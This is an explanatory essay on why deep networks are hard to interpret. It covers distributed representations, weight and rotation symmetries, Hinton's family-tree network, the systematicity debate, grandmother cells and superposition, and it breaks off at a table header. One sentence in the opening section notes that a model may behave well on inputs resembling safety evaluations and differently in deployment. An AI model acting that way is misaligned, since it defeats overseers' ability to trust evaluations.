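# Why deep networks are hard to interpret: distributed representations and the gap between model internals and human concepts

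## How a trained network comes to follow rules that nobody wrote

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a great many small, similar calculations. People write the code for the calculations, but training sets the numbers that determine their combined result. Training is an automatic procedure that adjusts these numbers bit by bit until the outputs are close to the ones people wanted. "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn," Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. This research tries to find out what a trained network has learned and why it produces the outputs it does.

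People want to know how a network reaches its answers partly for practical reasons. Two networks can give identical answers on a test even though one uses a method that works elsewhere and the other uses a shortcut that fails when the inputs change. Barez and colleagues add that a model can behave well on inputs that resemble a safety evaluation and differently in use. Another reason is curiosity, since a network trained on a hard task may contain a solution its developers never thought of. According to the survey, whether understanding a model helps make it safer remains largely untested.

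In a 2016 paper on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons a system can be opaque. A company or a government may keep the workings secret. The workings may be open, but most people lack the technical training to read them. And a system may be hard to follow even for an expert who has every file, because optimisation over thousands or millions of dimensions does not match the way people reason and put things into words. Publishing the files would deal with the secrecy, and teaching would help with the lack of training. Interpretability researchers mostly have both the files and the training already, so their obstacle is the mismatch between the optimisation and human reasoning.

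### A network that reads handwritten digits

In *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the first chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen builds a small network that classifies scanned digits from 0 to 9. The program is 74 lines long. Each scan is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is 784 numbers, from 0.0 for white to 1.0 for black. These feed into 30 neurons, which feed into another 10, one for each digit. The network's answer is the digit whose neuron has the highest value.

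A neuron, in this sense, is one computing unit that outputs a single number for each input. Neurons that work side by side form a layer, and a layer between the input and the output is a hidden layer. Networks with two or more hidden layers count as deep. Nielsen's has one, and it is hard enough to read as it is. Each neuron computes

output = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the neuron's list of input numbers, and w is its list of weights, which are adjustable numbers that set how strongly each input counts. The dot product w · x multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. The bias b, also adjustable, shifts this total up or down, and σ squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1.

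Suppose a scan has ink on only three pixels, with values 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and one hidden neuron has weights of 0.9, −1.2 and 2.0 for those pixels and a bias of −0.4. (A real digit covers far more pixels, but the arithmetic is the same.) The neuron's whole computation is to take the dot product, 0.9 − 0.96 + 1.0 = 0.94, add the bias to get 0.54, and apply σ, which gives about 0.63. One can also think of its 784 weights as a picture laid over the grid. The dot product is large when the ink falls where the weights are positive and misses where they are negative.

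Each of the 30 hidden neurons has 784 weights and a bias, for a total of 23,550 numbers. Each of the ten output neurons has 30 weights and a bias, which adds 310. The network therefore has 23,860 adjustable numbers, or parameters, which the program initially sets to random values.

Training needs a score for how wrong the network is. This score is the loss, and Nielsen uses

L = (1/2n) Σ ‖y − a‖²,

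where n is the number of training images, a is the list of ten outputs for an image, and y is the list people wanted, with a 1 in the place of the correct digit and 0 everywhere else. For each weight, calculus gives the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent then moves every weight a short way downhill:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w.

The number η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Biases follow the same rule.

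Suppose that at one step of training, the "7" output neuron gives 0.6 for an image of a 7 when it should give 1. Its share of the loss on that image is ½ × 0.4² = 0.08. A weight connects the hidden neuron above, whose output is 0.63, to this output neuron. The slope of the loss with respect to that weight is (0.6 − 1) × 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) × 0.63, or about −0.06. With Nielsen's learning rate of 3.0, the update adds about 0.18 to the weight, so the output for a similar 7 will be a little higher next time. In practice, the program averages the slopes over ten images before each update, and it updates all 23,860 parameters at once.

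Nielsen ran this over 50,000 training images thirty times, for a total of 150,000 updates. The network correctly classified 9,129 of 10,000 unseen test images after the first pass, and 9,542 at its best.

### What training puts in the place of a rule

A programmer asked to detect a 7 would probably begin with a horizontal stroke at the top, joined at its right end to a stroke that slants down and to the left. The programmer would then have to specify how level the top stroke must be, allow for 7s with a bar through the middle, and exclude 1s with a flag so long that they pass the test. Nielsen describes the same problem with the loop and tail of a 9, and says that anyone who tries to make such rules precise soon gets lost in exceptions.

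The one great advantage of written rules is that anybody can read them and say why they fail. A much cruder program of his, for example, calculates the average darkness of each digit in the training images and assigns a new image to the digit with the closest average. It gets only 2,225 of the 10,000 test images right, in part because a 2 written with a thin pen has about as much ink as an ordinary 1.

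The trained network recognizes a 7 using an output neuron with 30 weights and a bias, which takes its input from 30 hidden neurons with 784 weights each. Those hidden neurons also serve the other nine digits, and no part of the network can be read as a written rule for 7s. Nielsen guesses that, for the digit 0, four hidden neurons might each respond to one piece of the ring, with the output neuron adding up the evidence. A sensible person might design a network this way, but Nielsen warns that the trained network need not work like this.

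People did choose the architecture (how many neurons, in what arrangement), the training images with their correct answers, the loss and the learning rate. The loss stands in for the actual goal, which was to get as many images right as possible. A tiny change in one weight usually leaves the number of correct images unchanged, so that number gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Nielsen uses the squared error because it changes smoothly. The decision rule is whatever set of weights brings the squared error down on those 50,000 images, which is why networks are often said to be grown rather than built. If every 7 in the training images happened to sit slightly to the left of the grid, weights that responded to position could lower the loss as effectively as weights that responded to shape, and nothing in the procedure favors shape.

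For each scan, the hidden layer outputs a list of 30 numbers, called the layer's activation vector. A direction is a fixed pattern across a layer's neurons, and the dot product measures how much an activation vector points along it. For example, in a layer with three neurons instead of 30, the activation vector (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) has a dot product of 1.18 with the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), while (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) has a dot product of only 0.20 with it.

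A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. For example, "has a horizontal stroke near the top" would be a feature if the digit network used it. A single neuron might represent a feature, or a direction across many neurons might. In the second case, each neuron also takes part in other patterns, and this is called a distributed representation.

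### Why the weights do not explain themselves

Swapping hidden neurons 4 and 17 in the digit network, along with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, changes none of the network's answers, because each output neuron adds up the same 30 terms in a different order. There are 30! ways to order the 30 hidden neurons, about 2.65 × 10³², and each gives a different list of weights for the same behaviour. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) gives the general count as the product of the factorials of the hidden layers' sizes, provided no two neurons in a layer have identical incoming weights and bias.

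Neurons that use the sigmoid function σ allow another change. Because σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z), we can reverse the signs of a hidden neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, then adjust the output biases to compensate. The neuron's value now falls for the strokes that used to raise it, but the network's answers are again the same. With two choices for each of 30 neurons, the number of equivalent networks grows to roughly 2.8 × 10⁴¹.

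These numbers are startling, but reordering makes a network only slightly harder to interpret, because the same 30 neurons are still there. "Neuron 4" may refer to different neurons in two copies of the network, but someone who has worked out what a neuron does in one copy can look for the matching neuron in the other. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys proofs that some kinds of network have no equivalences more troublesome than these. If two networks with tanh neurons, which are closely related to sigmoid neurons, compute the same function, then under certain conditions their weights differ only by reordering and sign flips. Networks of ReLU neurons, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, can have further, less obvious equivalences.

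A more serious obstacle is that training can settle on solutions whose parts do different jobs. The standard small case is XOR, a task with two inputs, each 0 or 1, where the output should be 1 when exactly one input is 1. Two ReLU neurons are enough, and a person can check at least two ways of doing it by hand:

- ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

In the upper formula, one neuron responds only when x₁ alone is on, and the other only when x₂ alone is on. In the lower formula, one neuron counts how many inputs are on, and the other responds when both are on, so that the output neuron can subtract its contribution from the count. The two networks give the same answers on the four inputs that XOR covers, so testing only those inputs could not reveal that the networks differ. On (0.5, 0.5), which XOR does not cover, the upper network returns 0 and the lower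 returns 1.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-neuron networks on XOR from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions, which fell into two families. They compared the networks' internal activations using a method common in neuroscience and machine learning, a table of how similar the activation vectors are for every pair of inputs. The tables from one family were nearly uncorrelated with those from the other.

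They also proved the stronger result that networks computing exactly the same function can have nearly unrelated tables. Adding a hidden neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero changes the activation vectors, because the neuron responds to the inputs, but it has no effect on the output. Enough scaled-up copies of that neuron will dominate the table. The group used this method to make a network from one family closely resemble a network from the other internally, without changing what it computed. The more spare neurons a network has, the further its table can be changed this way, up to a limit that does not depend on the function.

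This result concerns which networks can exist, and training may seldom produce the extreme ones. Theiss and colleagues also show that the ambiguity can disappear. Under conditions that all six XOR solutions meet, the networks that compute a given function with the smallest sum of squared weights share a single table, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the output. Many training recipes penalise large weights, so real networks may well lie closer to this case, though nobody can tell from their outputs alone.

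### The shared vector inside a transformer

Current language models are transformers, which contain the same kinds of parts as the digit network on a far larger scale. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps one long vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which contains the layer's neurons. The MLP block multiplies the stream vector by a matrix (a grid of weights), applies a function like σ or ReLU to each neuron separately, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream.

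It would be natural to suppose that each coordinate of the stream, say the 512th number in the vector, stands for something. The mathematics gives no reason to expect it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the argument in a few lines. Write the MLP block as F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), and let Q be a rotation, which turns all vectors together and leaves their lengths and the angles between them alone. Its reverse is Qᵀ. Now rotate the stream, so that x becomes Qx, and counter-rotate the weights, so that W_in becomes W_in Qᵀ and W_out becomes Q W_out. The block's output is then

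Q W_out σ(W_in Qᵀ Q x) = Q W_out σ(W_in x) = Q F(x).

Qᵀ cancels Q before the numbers reach the neurons, so every neuron has the same value as before. The block adds the same vector to the stream as before, rotated to match. If we change every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it in this way, including those at the beginning and end of the model, the model produces the same output for every text, though nearly every number in the stream has changed.

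Transformers rescale the stream before each block. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, shows that the symmetry is exact when the rescaling is the kind known as RMSNorm. An older kind, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction and breaks the symmetry unless someone first rewrites the model. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, uses the symmetry to rotate real models into versions that are easier to compress.

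The same argument fails for neurons because the function σ acts on each one separately, so a rotation applied just before σ does not cancel afterwards. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) tested this by randomly rotating the signals entering the neurons of a trained network, freezing those layers and retraining the later ones. The error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained, so the individual neurons in that network could not be swapped for arbitrary directions. But the neurons did not match between networks trained from different random starts, which suggests that training does not converge on a standard set of neurons.

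The transformer architecture treats all directions in the residual stream alike, so in theory its coordinates should have no special significance. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated evidence that they have some special significance in trained models. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. A procedure that works coordinate by coordinate can affect the coordinates differently from other directions.

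The mark Adam leaves on the coordinates may not help much in interpreting a network. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared separately trained transformers of the same design, including nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and found that their residual streams differed by something close to a random rotation. If Adam had given the coordinates strong and stable meanings, we would expect the copies to differ only by a reshuffling of coordinates. As a result, a steering vector, which is a direction researchers add to the stream to change a model's output, can work in one copy and fail in another, with no sign in the first that it will. Once the rotation between two models is known, correcting for it takes one matrix multiplication.

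## Hinton's family-tree network and the dispute over symbols

An early network that was small enough for a person to read dealt with family relationships. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), Geoffrey Hinton drew up two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Colin, for example, is the son of Victoria and James, and his counterpart Alfonso is the son of Lucia and Marco.

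Twelve relations connect the people: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. Hinton counts 104 facts, 52 for each tree. A fact is a person and a relation with all the correct answers, so "Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer" counts once. Counting each answer separately would give 112. The network had to take a person and a relation and supply the answer.

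The input layer has 24 neurons for people and 12 for relations. To ask about Colin's aunts, Hinton turned on the Colin neuron and the has-aunt neuron and left the others off. The 24 people neurons feed into a group of six hidden neurons, and the 12 relation neurons feed into another six. Both groups feed into a layer of 12, which feeds into a layer of six, which feeds into 24 output neurons, one for each person. The network has 576 weights, not counting biases. Colin's input code is no more similar to his sister Charlotte's than to an Italian grandfather's. Hinton chose this code so that the input would give no hint of a person's age, nationality or family. The later layers receive information about the input person only through the six hidden neurons connected to the people neurons.

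Hinton trained the network by gradient descent and found the slopes by backpropagation, which starts from the errors at the output and works backwards. Write yᵢ for the output of neuron i, wⱼᵢ for the weight from neuron i to neuron j, and δⱼ for the slope of the loss with respect to neuron j's total input. The slope for the weight is then δⱼyᵢ, and a hidden neuron's δ comes from the neurons it feeds:

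δᵢ = yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) Σⱼ wⱼᵢ δⱼ.

When the question is about someone else, Colin's input neuron outputs 0, so the slopes for his six weights are also 0. Only questions about Colin therefore shape his pattern in the six-neuron group. The network uses the same later weights for everyone, so it can most easily answer correctly for two people with similar relatives if their patterns are similar.

After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, the network answered all 100 correctly, with outputs above 0.8 for every right answer and below 0.2 for every wrong one. Hinton trained the network twice, from different random weights, and tested it each time on the four facts he had left out, with 0.5 as the dividing line. One network got all four right and the other got three. Eight test answers are not many, and later researchers found that networks of this kind generalize poorly when many more facts are missing.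 Still, a method that only associated people who had appeared together would have done badly on these questions, because in training the person in each question had never appeared with the correct answer and had appeared with others.

### What the six neurons came to stand for

Hinton interpreted the six person neurons by drawing the 24 incoming weights of each. Neuron 1 mainly separates the English from the Italians. Neuron 2 encodes generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate value. Neuron 6 encodes the branch of the family. None of these properties is stated in the input or the facts.

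The learned features help because one weight can serve many facts. In both trees, the father of anyone in the youngest generation belongs to the middle generation. A neuron in the next layer that responds to "youngest" together with "father" can therefore favour middle-generation answers to every such question. Hinton calls this a micro-inference. Most of the person neurons hardly distinguish English people from their Italian counterparts, so much of what the network learns about one tree carries over to the other. As a result, the right person's counterpart in the other tree is slightly active in the output on all four test questions.

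None of the six person neurons encodes sex, which is probably one of the first properties a person would list. According to Hinton, this is because each of the twelve relations already fixes the sex of the answer, so the sex of the person in the question adds nothing. It would have been useful if he had included a relation such as "spouse". One of the six relation neurons only predicts the sex of the answer. A researcher who searched only the person neurons would have missed this and might have wrongly concluded that the network did not represent sex.

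Hinton made the weights easier to read by shrinking each one by 0.2% after every update, so that a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. This weight decay amounts to a penalty on the sum of squared weights, the quantity that Theiss and colleagues used to select one internal geometry among many. Weight decay can also make a network harder to interpret, because it sometimes produces near-duplicate neurons. Two neurons with weights of w/2 can have the same combined effect as one neuron with weight w, but their sum of squares is smaller, since (w/2)² + (w/2)² < w².

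Hinton's interpretation is also incomplete, because he gives meanings for only three of the six neurons that encode the person. He had drawn the family trees himself, so he knew which properties to look for.

### One neuron for each thing, or a pattern over many

The family-tree network uses both standard kinds of code. Its input and output layers are localist, with one neuron for each person. Its six person neurons form a distributed code, in which each person is a pattern of activity across all six.

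With n on/off neurons, a localist code can represent n things, one per neuron, while a distributed code can represent up to 2ⁿ, because each combination of on and off can stand for a different thing. Six neurons can represent six people in a localist code and up to 64 in a distributed one. With 24 neurons, the distributed limit is 16,777,216.

The saving is largest when things have properties that vary separately. Hinton asks in his later slides, *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, whether we have a neuron for "big, yellow, Volkswagen". With three sizes, ten colours and fifty makes of car, representing every combination with its own neuron would take 1,500 neurons, while having one for each size, each colour and each make would take 63.

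But a localist code can represent several people at once without ambiguity. Colin has two aunts, Margaret and Jennifer, and the output layer can represent both by turning on the neuron for each. In a distributed code, two patterns combined may look like a third. If Margaret were 110000 and Jennifer 001100, the two together would give 111100, which might be the pattern for Arthur.

It is also not enough for each thing to have its own pattern. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) describe a neuron that should fire for the words "wig" and "leg" but not for the non-words "weg" and "lig". Suppose it receives one weighted input for each letter present and fires when the total exceeds a threshold. The totals for "wig" and "leg" must together exceed twice the threshold, and the totals for "weg" and "lig" must together be at most twice the threshold. But both pairs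 contain the same letters in the same positions, so their combined totals are equal and no weights can meet both conditions. XOR presents the same obstacle, and adding neurons for the letter pairs "wi" and "le" removes it here. A code therefore has to make the right combinations available to the next layer, and the 2ⁿ limit on the number of patterns does not measure whether it does.

### Coarse coding, generalization and damage

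Neurons that are individually imprecise can together form a precise code. Suppose 100 on/off neurons record the position of a dot in a square with sides of length 1. A localist scheme divides the square into a 10 by 10 grid and assigns one neuron to each cell. As the dot moves straight across from left to right, the code takes ten different values.

Suppose instead that each neuron has a circular zone of radius 0.2, centred at random, and is on whenever the dot is inside it. The dot's path crosses every zone whose centre lies within 0.2 of the path, which is about 40 of the 100. The code changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone, so it takes roughly 80 values, ignoring effects at the edges of the square. Each neuron locates the dot much less precisely than a grid neuron would, but the 100 together locate it more precisely.

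Hinton and colleagues call this coarse coding, and they show that its accuracy a follows

a ∝ n rᵏ⁻¹,

where n is the number of neurons, r is the radius of the zones and k is the number of dimensions. The accuracy of a grid grows only with the kth root of n. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes a coarse code 32 times as accurate.

The zones cannot grow indefinitely, because the code no longer separates dots well when several fall inside the same zones. The method therefore needs the things it encodes to be sparse. Nearby dots also turn on nearly the same neurons, so they affect the rest of the network in nearly the same way. This helps in tasks where neighbouring dots need similar responses, but is a handicap in other tasks.

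The first benefit the chapter claims, automatic generalization, also comes from similar things having similar effects. Suppose chimpanzees have the pattern 11110 and gorillas 11101, with the first three neurons active for all apes. The network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adding 0.25 to the weight from each active neuron to a "likes onions" neuron. This raises the total for chimpanzees by 1 and the total for gorillas by 0.75, without any training on gorillas. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the weights from the shared neurons fall, and the prediction that chimpanzees like onions comes to depend mainly on what distinguishes them from other apes.

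In a localist network, changing the weights of the chimpanzee neuron doesn't change what the network has learned about gorillas. For learning to carry over, a designer has to add another mechanism, such as letting activity spread between related neurons. Hinton and colleagues admit that the network is then hard to tell apart from a distributed one.

The second benefit is that the network tolerates damage. In one simulation, a network with 20 neurons in its middle layer learned 20 three-letter strings and their randomly chosen meanings, with each middle neuron taking part in many words. It was right 99.9% of the time. When one middle neuron was removed, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, typically spread over several words. If each word had had its own middle neuron, the same damage would have eliminated one word completely, causing about 500 errors. In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced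 exactly the meaning of a different word. The chapter compares this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a person may see "peach" and say "apricot".

The simulation has as many middle neurons as words, so it does not show that distributed representations save neurons. A localist network with spare copies of each neuron would also survive damage, but a related result is harder for it to reproduce. The group added noise to the weights, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network on only some of the words. Accuracy also improved on the words left out, though they were unrelated in meaning to the others. All the words depended on the same weights, so repairing the weights for some words partly repaired them for the rest.

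This makes the network harder to interpret, because no single weight stores a particular word.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

In the 1980s, people who thought the mind works like such networks called their view connectionism. Its main rival was the classical view that thinking is the manipulation of structured symbols, as in a computer program. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended the classical view by arguing from what they called the systematicity of thought.

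Any native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". A tourist with a phrase book might easily know only one of them, because a phrase book is a list of separate items. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute the native speaker's ability to the two sentences having the same parts in different places. They argue that thought is systematic in the same way. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two thoughts must also share parts, and mental processes must be able to use those parts. A network that represents thoughts as plain patterns of activity need not meet this condition. It could use unrelated patterns for the two thoughts, and could easily have the first without the second.

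Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that words are parts of a sentence in a stronger sense than the activities of neurons are parts of a distributed pattern. If one neuron in the pattern for "cup" stands for "has a handle", its activity gives us information about cups. But we can take the word "Mary" out of "John loves Mary" and put it in a different position in another sentence.

They also criticize a scheme that Hinton and colleagues had proposed, which uses a separate neuron for each thing in each role, such as John-as-subject and Mary-as-object, alongside a neuron for "loves". This distinguishes "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". However, the neurons for John-as-subject and John-as-object have no more in common with each other than either has with a neuron for "has a handle", so the scheme gives no reason why a network with one should have the other.

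The scheme also fails when it must represent two facts at once. If John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the active neurons are the same as if John loved Sally and Bill hated Mary, because the Mary-as-object neuron is active whether she is loved or hated. More specific neurons, such as one for John-as-lover-of-Mary, would avoid the confusion, but a network would need about as many neurons as there are sentences.

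The family-tree network has a version of this weakness. It uses different neurons, with different weights, for Colin in a question and Colin in an answer, and nothing connects them in advance. Hinton was aware of the problem. He argued that memory often needs the combination of a thing and its role. For example, to fill in the blank in "c-ip", it helps to have a neuron for "c in first place" rather than just "c". He also suggested that a network could have one standard pattern for each thing and translate it into the pattern for each role, but the family-tree network does not include such a translation.

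Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can carry out classical symbol processing, but say the network is then only the hardware for the mind's symbol system. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, puts this as a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to one.

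In their chapter, Hinton and colleagues warn against treating distributed representations as an alternative to symbolic schemes and recommend them as a way to implement such schemes. They add that the implementation matters because it brings properties, such as automatic generalization, that we would not expect from the symbolic description.

Several researchers built networks to meet the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists models from at least five groups and finds it generally unclear whether they succeed. *Systematicity*, which compares networks with human subjects, reports strong evidence that people generalize from structure alone, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had claimed. In its simulations, tensor networks, which can bind a thing to its role by multiplying the vectors for the two, generalized as far as people did, but two more widely used kinds of network did not.

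### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, agrees that mental states have parts but denies that the parts have to be exact. He uses an example from Pylyshyn, who had suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. Smolensky imagines neurons for features such as "hot liquid", "burnt odor", "upright container with a handle" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain". The subtraction removes the container but leaves the liquid, the odor and the contact with porcelain, so the result represents coffee as it is in a cup. Starting from a can of coffee, or a man with coffee, would give a different pattern.

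In a computer program, the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs, and its context consists of the symbols around it. In Smolensky's networks, the pattern for coffee itself changes with the context. These patterns are similar enough to have similar effects, and he thinks this lets them do much of what an identical symbol does in a program.

More generally, he holds that symbols describe a network only approximately, and that exact laws apply at a lower level. He compares symbolic models to classical mechanics and network models to quantum mechanics. The symbolic description is fairly precise when someone consciously follows rules, as a beginner in physics might, but only rough for perception, fluent speech and an expert's intuition.

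Smolensky's account explains how a network could be more or less systematic, but not why a network that can represent one of the John-and-girl thoughts must be able to represent the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for the second explanation. A network might or might not develop reusable parts in training. Smolensky himself says it is "far from clear" that connectionist models have the computational power for high-level tasks.

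If he is right about the approximation, a label such as "coffee" on a pattern of activity will be slightly wrong in a different way in each context. The label could still be very useful, as Newton's laws are to engineers, as long as we know where it fails.

### Grandmother cells

The localist idea also had a long history in brain science, where it was often ridiculed. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT, told his students a comic story about a surgeon who removes all the brain cells that stand for a patient's mother and then moves on to the cells for grandmothers. "Grandmother cell" became the usual name for a brain cell that stands for one person or thing. Feldman (1986) took a more moderate position in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, rejecting both one neuron per concept and fully distributed codes in favour of a compact code closer to the former.

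In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues published recordings that made the idea seem more plausible. They worked with epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. One cell in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, fired for several different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for dozens of other pictures. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name, so it cannot have been responding only to how the pictures looked.

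Researchers can't show a patient everything the patient knows. Suppose a cell responds to 100 of the 20,000 people and things a patient knows, and the researchers show pictures of 100 of the 20,000 at random. Such a cell will respond to an average of 0.5 pictures. A little over 60% of such cells will respond to none, and about three quarters of the rest will respond to exactly one. The cells that respond to one picture will look like grandmother cells, though each would also respond to 99 other things. Quian Quiroga and his colleagues favoured this kind of explanation, and estimated that each cell might respond to between 50 and 150 things. The Aniston cell also turned out to respond to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

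The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended localist codes in a 2009 review. He argued that critics had attacked a caricature, since a brain with a localist code could have many cells for the same grandmother, and each could respond weakly to people who resemble her. In his view, the test of a localist code is whether one can tell from a single cell what the person is seeing.

Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman raised the sampling problem in reply. David Plaut and James McClelland replied that a distributed code can contain very selective neurons. They also thought it was hard to say, under a localist theory, which things get their own neuron. For example, a neuron could stand for your grandmother, her face, or your grandmother as she looked in 1985.

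Bowers and colleagues later gave a reason why selective neurons might arise in training. In 2014 they trained a network to hold several words in memory at once, using the same neurons for all of them, and it developed localist codes for letters and words. The more words it had to hold at once, the more localist neurons it developed. Localist codes can represent several items at once without ambiguity, which is how Hinton's output layer can indicate both of Colin's aunts and no one else.

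The six person neurons in the family-tree network are not localist by Bowers's test. Neuron 1 mainly distinguishes the twelve English people from the twelve Italians, so nobody could tell from it alone that the question was about Colin. But its role is easy to understand once Hinton has pointed it out. A neuron can help represent many people and still have a meaning that can be stated in one word, so distribution alone does not make a network impossible to interpret. This network was easier to interpret because the task required only a few properties and people already had words for them.

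## A small network that stores five features in two dimensions

The neurons Hinton interpreted in the family-tree network each had a single meaning, such as nationality or generation. In larger networks, many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, such as cats and cars. The leading explanation comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic. They trained very small networks on artificial data, so they knew exactly which features the data contained. Some of these networks stored more features than they had dimensions, which the group calls superposition. The directions for the features then have to overlap, so a neuron may take part in several of them and respond to several features. Other researchers had already suggested that this happens, but the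 group knew of no earlier clear demonstration in a neural network.

### Features as directions

The explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that each feature has its own direction and that an activation vector is a weighted sum of these directions:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ.

Here xᵢ is how strongly feature i is present and Wᵢ is its direction. The hypothesis is only that the activation vector is a linear function of the features. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the input. For example, "contains a dog" is not a weighted sum of pixels.

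One reason to expect this is that a neuron in the next layer starts by computing a dot product, so it can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature is a direction. There is also some direct evidence. In several systems that represent words as vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". In *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues gave an image-recognition network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. The activation vectors for the first two pictures added up to roughly the vector for the third. The researchers found the same effect in ten further examples, but not when they added the pixels instead. These results show that some features combine by addition, but a network could represent others differently.

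### What the network learned

The toy network receives a list x of n feature values, compresses it into m numbers, and tries to restore the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction for feature i, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. To restore feature i, the network therefore takes the dot product of h with Wᵢ, adds a bias and sets a negative result to zero. The entries of WᵀW are the overlaps Wᵢ · Wⱼ between directions.

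In the artificial data, each feature is absent with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. This imitates real tasks, in which some features matter more than others. A network that has to tell dog breeds apart, for example, gains a lot from detecting floppy ears.

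In one experiment, the network had two dimensions in which to store five features of differing importance. When every feature was present in every input, it gave the two most important features directions at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

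The ReLU makes this possible. For inputs in which only one feature is present, at full strength, the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)².

The first sum gets smaller as the network represents more features. The second is interference, the false signal that feature i produces in the output for feature j. When two directions have a negative overlap, the ReLU sets the false signal to zero, so two features with opposite directions add nothing to this sum as long as they do not occur together. Without the ReLU, a negative overlap would increase the loss as much as a positive one, and storing more features than dimensions would never reduce the loss. The group also trained networks without the ReLU, and these always kept only the m most important features.

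### The pentagon by hand

Suppose the five directions are vectors of length 1 at angles of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, numbered 1 to 5, and each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). Neighbouring directions overlap by cos 72° = 0.309, and non-neighbouring directions by cos 144° = −0.809. Every bias is −0.309, which exactly cancels the false signal from one neighbour.

If only feature 1 is present, its output is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. The outputs for features 2 and 5 are 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and those for features 3 and 4 are −0.809 − 0.309, which the ReLU sets to 0. Only feature 1 has a nonzero output, though it is below the correct value of 1. Trained networks compensate by making the vectors slightly longer than 1.

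If neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both present, each has a total of 1 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 1. The other three totals are negative, so the network reproduces the input exactly.

If only features 1 and 3 are present, each gets 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, so the network outputs zero for both. Feature 2, which is absent but lies between them, gets 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309 and is the only feature with a nonzero output.

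When features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, the activation vector is W₁ + W₃ = 0.618 W₂. Feature 2 alone at a strength of 0.618 would produce the same vector, so no method of reading the two numbers can distinguish these cases.

Whether the pentagon is worth these errors depends on how often features occur together. Suppose the five features are equally important and occur independently. The table compares three arrangements by their average squared error, summed over the five features. When an arrangement leaves out a feature, the network outputs that feature's average value.

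| Share of inputs containing each feature | Two features stored | Two opposite pairs | Pentagon |
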